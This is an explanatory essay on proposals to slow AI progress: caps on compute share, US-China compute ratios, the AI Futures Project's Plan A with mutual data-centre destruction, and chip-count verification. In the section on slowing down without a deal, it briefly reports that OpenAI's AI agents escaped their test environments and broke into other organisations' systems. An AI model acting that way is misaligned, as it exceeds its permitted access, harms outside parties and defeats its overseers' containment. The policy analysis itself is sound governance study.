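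Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. Leicht thinks that without one, politicians would choose something blunt, such as closing a laboratory, banning new models or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. Preparing a moderate limit could appeal even to people who want fast progress, because it might prevent a harsher crackdown. Leicht also thinks America's lead is now large enough that competition with China does not rule out the United States acting alone.

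Leicht sorts the options into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress itself. He would eventually use all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they seem easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game them. Larsen and Dean's work on auditing supports both views, since counting GPU-hours is simple but determining what they were used for is much harder.

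Share caps can also appeal to politicians and executives who care little about an intelligence explosion. Leicht notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who is sceptical of that danger, favours spending more compute on products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that his company might shift more compute from research to serving users. Leicht adds that cynics might see this as convenient for Meta, which has been better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

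### What companies have done

By early December 2026, no leading AI company appeared to have accepted a cap on the share of its compute it uses for capabilities, or to have published an audited breakdown of its compute. Zuckerberg's remark was a suggestion. A company that moves compute to customers for commercial reasons can also move it back.

Some of the groundwork for a share cap exists. Anthropic has given METR's evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project wants for auditors, and many companies have begun sharing safety information with METR for its risk reports. Gan calculated the share of compute for paying customers from figures in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. A share cap would require a separate figure for capabilities research, but the filing grouped that research with free users and internal work. Anthropic has said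 that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. That would be about 4 percent of all its compute if research used two-thirds of the total, far below the 25 percent minimum in the August proposal.

How much compute a percentage pledge provides depends on the total it applies to. In the best-known earlier promise, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that point to research on controlling superintelligence, over four years. Because that total was fixed, the pledged compute would have been less than 1 percent of OpenAI's total after three years if the company's compute had tripled every year.

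## Proposals for a compute agreement between the United States and China

A government can impose a share limit only on companies it can regulate. If American companies cut their research and Chinese companies didn't, China could catch up, so several groups have proposed limits that both countries would accept. Few of these proposals specify a ratio between American and Chinese compute, but each would preserve, change or remove the current ratio.

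### What each kind of limit does to the ratio

Suppose the United States has 9 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, in line with Parrack's estimate of 9 to 1. MIRI's draft treaty would cap both countries' training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If each country used all its chips for training, the United States could still complete about 770 runs of that size a day, and China about 86. The United States could also run nine times as many copies of a finished model as China. MIRI's draft also limits chip production, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and these limits would make it harder for China to catch up later.

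A ratio fixed at 9 to 1 would preserve the American lead however large the two stocks became. Parity would remove that lead, but it would require China to add 8 million chips, the United States to give up 8 million, or a combination of additions and cuts totaling 8 million. If the United States insists on nine times China's stock and China insists on equality, the product of their target ratios, rs, is 9, compared with 7/6 at the Washington naval conference.

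| Proposal | What it limits | US compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE Act | US chip exports | At least 20 |
| Moolenaar's letter | US chip exports | At least 10 |
| Freeze at the present ratio | Both countries' total stocks | About 9 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs and chip production | About 9 at the start, with no required ratio |
| Parrack's pacing | American research compute | About 9 overall, perhaps 1 or 2 in research |
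| Plan A | How capable AI may become | 10 before the deal, 1.75 in 2040 |
| Parity | Both countries' total stocks | 1 |

The SCALE Act, Moolenaar's letter and Parrack's pacing wouldn't need China's consent.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement that makes this possible is called Plan A. The project recommends Plan A but, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), puts the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 percent.

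In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases, and their suppliers declare their sales, so that analysts can compare the two. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than about 2,800. Nobody may start a new training run in the meantime. Finished models can keep running, but each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that companies aren't training new ones.

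When training resumes in 2030, new rules require companies to publish their research, though what customers do with AI stays private. Governments also limit how capable models may be. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries raise this limit together. Because algorithms are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. Governments stop raising the limit in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, and researchers spend the next five years learning how to make superintelligence safe.

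Plan A steers companies towards improving AI with more chips rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off data centres but can't take back leaked algorithms. As a result, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another 100-fold by 2040, as Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates from the plan's figures.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
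|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

In Plan A's scenario, the American compute lead over China falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1, close to the 5:3 naval ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 and came to resent. None of the plan's four principles (buying time, publishing research, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible) requires this outcome, so a real treaty based on Plan A could produce a different ratio.

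The American surplus still grows in absolute terms. If the world had 100 units of compute before the deal and a million in 2040, the difference between the two countries would rise from 72 units to 150,000. Plan A equalizes what each side's AI can do, but the country with more chips can still run more of it.

Under the plan, countries use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with the AI Futures Project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. Without a common limit, small differences in growth rates would soon upset the balance between countries. In Alexander's example, if one economy grows by 150 percent a year and another by 100 percent, the first is nine times as large after ten years.

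### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Larger stocks of compute would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that basis, Davidson calculates that an explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one before the deal. After a breakdown in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, so a year's progress might take a day.

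Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could easily reach them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres but should expect to lose its own.

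Some chips stay outside this arrangement, in the same proportions as before the deal, so carrying out the threat would restore the old 10 to 1 ratio. Davidson points out that this gives China a reason not to enforce the agreement. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The United States would gain relative to China but lose almost everything it had built since the deal.

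Davidson would instead halt the growth in hardware first and let software improve slowly. This would roughly preserve the present ratio and leave less compute available for a race. Governments could allow more chips later if they needed to, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The main drawbacks are that secret projects could steal better algorithms and that, in Davidson's view, progress through extra compute is probably safer. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario also favoured heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, and thought these might gain 15 to 30 years.

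The AI Futures Project accepts part of the criticism. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* of the plan, lead author Thomas Larsen thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

### Who would settle disputes?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but says little about how they would decide what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

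Treaties normally reduce what governments have to fight over. The critic doubts that either government would expose its economy to its main rival without knowing how they would settle disagreements. The critic also thinks a procedure for settling them would be hard to find, because two countries with equal votes can't break a tie and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. Kokotajlo also argued that published research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but experts might disagree for days about whether an AI project had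 become dangerous. A government might also use the threat of destruction for other reasons, for example if it thought its rival's economy depended more on AI.

A numerical limit would settle some of these disputes in advance. If a treaty set China's stock at a ninth of America's, the presidents wouldn't have to negotiate each time a company wanted more chips, although their officials could still argue about the count. A ceiling on capability, by contrast, would require a new judgement whenever researchers discovered something the drafters hadn't foreseen.

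### Would China accept second place?

Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a much larger share of the world's compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the terms most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Chinese leaders, however, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections would not remove either objection, because they only check whether a country is keeping its promises.

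Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, similarly worries about the balance of power. If the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, and would also have the advantage of its industrial capacity.

Kokotajlo argues that the leading country has its own reasons to want restraint. Superintelligent AI could turn on the country that built it or help a president become a dictator at home, both of which are much less likely with nuclear weapons. An American government might therefore accept a smaller lead in exchange for more safety. Kokotajlo also thinks that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it might lose interest, but the United States might then become more interested.

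China's leaders may not see themselves as losing a race to superintelligence. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan says they aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, rather than to build artificial general intelligence. A government with those priorities might accept a cap on training runs more readily than a limit on its total stock of chips, because it would need many chips to run finished models across the economy.

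China's public proposals emphasise cooperation and technology sharing. At the opening of a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Friedman notes that Chinese policy supports international work on AI safety but also insists on sovereignty, the right to development and the ability to make key technology at home. An agreement that froze China's share of compute would conflict with those commitments.

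Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. They had already favoured cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched recent American reasoning models with its r1 model.

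The threat could help by making having no deal less attractive to China. President Harding had the same tactic in mind before the Washington naval conference. But such a threat works only if the United States will hold back when China cooperates. If Congress required officials to deny nearly every chip sale regardless of what China did, the United States would have less left to threaten and could bargain only by offering to lift restrictions.

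The threat would also need to affect something China wants. Beijing has kept most of the H200s it could have imported out of the mainland, so threatening to withhold more might not achieve much. Rented computing power and chipmaking equipment may provide more leverage, though that leverage might not last if Chinese chipmaking grows strongly. Using it would also strengthen the argument in Beijing for self-reliance.

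Goldstein and Salib object to permanent inferiority, so a treaty might start with an unequal ratio and let China's share rise on a schedule. The London naval treaty scheduled Japan's share of heavy cruisers to fall, which gave Japan a reason to leave before that happened. If China's share were set to rise, the United States would instead have a reason to leave early.

### Slowing down without a deal

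Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its research even without an agreement from China. Under this proposal, companies would run their AI research below full speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while continuing to serve customers. American models are only a few months ahead, but China would need years to close the American lead in compute. Anthropic, which also wants to protect that lead, attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to talent and partly to loopholes in export controls and the copying of American models.

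Research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. This is close to the square root of the compute ratio, which Gan's model uses. The United States could use part of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute for research as China and extend its lead.

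Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China devotes half a unit to research. If one American company matched China's research compute, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5. The United States would then have about 17 times as much compute as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, which is Parrack's figure. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would fall to 14.

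Parrack also thinks companies might lose little time by slowing down. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A steadier pace might prevent some setbacks like these. It would also give companies time to improve their security. Without that improvement, China could steal or copy much of what they had achieved.

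Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, so that each company would have less than the national advantage of 9 to 1. In the example above, an American company with a tenth of the country's compute would have 0.9 units, so it would need more than half of its chips to match a pooled Chinese project of half a unit. A larger company could match it more easily, and the American government could arrange for companies to work together.

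Export controls might also fail. With a lead of only 3 to 1, the United States could match the same share of Chinese research and still have five times as much compute left for everything else. Pacing would remain possible, but with much less room for error. A government that planned to slow its companies for several years would therefore depend heavily on preventing smuggling and enforcing limits on rentals and chipmaking equipment.

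The other danger is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Keeping American research compute at twice China's would guard against this. It would be a relative limit, like Churchill's promise to build two ships for each one Germany added. But Washington would need to know how much compute China was using for research, which is even harder to estimate than the number of chips China owns. Under the square-root rule, twice the compute would make research only about 1.4 times as fast, so a serious underestimate of China's compute or a stolen algorithm could cancel the advantage.

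According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has moved towards a similar position and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress depends largely on following American progress, so slowing American companies should slow Chinese ones too. The stronger this dependence is, the less the United States would risk by going first, but the dependence would weaken as Chinese companies approached the frontier and made more of their own discoveries.

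### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose a treaty and reject the assumptions behind it. They think China favours arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if others slow down while it speeds up.

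International AI governance has been compared with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This precedent is a strong objection to the parts of Plan A that require companies to publish their research, because China would keep what it had learned even if the deal collapsed. It is a weaker objection to a cap on chips or training runs, which wouldn't require anyone to share algorithms.

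Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is almost impossible. The same model can write a legal document and help with a cyberattack without any visible change in a country's equipment. That makes it hard to ban particular uses of AI, but inspectors can count the chips a model runs on without knowing what it is writing. Dodge and Hochberg themselves list chipmaking tools and advanced packaging as points where the United States could obstruct China, and an agreement could use the same points to track new chips.

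The argument about cheating is harder to answer, since a country could exploit any delay between a breach and the response. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports discussing pacing with China, responds to distrust in general by arguing that a deal needs mutual self-interest rather than trust. But self-interest supports a deal only if each side can detect the other's cheating before the other gains too much from it.

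### Finding large runs and counting every chip

To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors have to find every site that could exceed it, while enforcing a ratio requires them to know how much compute each country has in total. The United Nations lists the amount, use and approximate location of compute among the things that governments could verify now or in the near future, but these tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

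Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough power for 10,000 H100s. A hidden site just below that size would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so governments could rely largely on satellites to enforce a cap at that level. The same site could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the detection of hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as better algorithms force governments to lower the limit.

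A ratio depends on small sites even if none of them could train a powerful model alone. Suppose China declared 1 million H100-equivalents and hid another 500,000 at a hundred sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need more than six years to perform 10^27 FLOP. An American lead that officials believed to be 9 to 1 would nevertheless be only 6 to 1. (If China linked the sites over a network, they might break a cap on training runs too.)

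Public information falls well short of a complete count. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, had located only 15 percent of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Its search covered only large sites, so governments with inspectors, sales records and spies could presumably locate many more chips.

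The AI Futures Project expects that after a year of declarations and inspections, each country could be confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. That would be accurate enough for a ratio if it meant 1 percent of the other country's own stock, but it might not be if it meant 1 percent of the world's compute. China has 8 percent of the world's compute at the start of Plan A, so 1 percent of the world's total would equal an eighth of China's stock.

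A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, the memory they use and the machines for producing them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If that worked, Koopmanschap and Barten explain, governments would need to search for hidden chips, the hardest part of counting, only when the agreement began. China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories, and the United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Friedman doubts that this could happen as quickly as Plan A assumes, since much of the verification equipment doesn't exist yet.

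Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the monitored country's security. A complete count of chips would include those that armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and a list of the chips' locations would help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs could ignore many small sites, but they would need to learn more about what the large ones were doing, which might expose algorithms or secret projects.

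Plan A resolves this conflict by accepting both kinds of exposure. Companies publish their algorithms, and governments deliberately put data centres where the other side can destroy them. Few governments would go that far. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks near-term research could lower the cost of verification and the risk to security, and so make more modest agreements possible.

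*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that governments could rely only on checking a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and running models. Two countries could keep to an agreed ratio of chips while one of them secretly used its share for research that the other thought too dangerous. A ratio meant only to preserve the balance of compute would be simpler to check, but an agreement meant to slow AI would also require inspectors to examine how the chips were used.

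### Official talks

American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI in September 2026. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress urged them to raise pacing. It thought important groups might not take the idea seriously until one of the governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility. By December the two countries had not agreed to any limit on compute, fixed or relative.

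Friedman would begin with much smaller steps than those in Plan A. The two governments would notify each other about large projects, allow limited visits to declared civilian data centres and test models together for specific dangers. In return, the United States could relax some export controls, provided China complied. The declarations and visits would give each government a better estimate of the other's stock of compute, though these measures wouldn't set a ratio.
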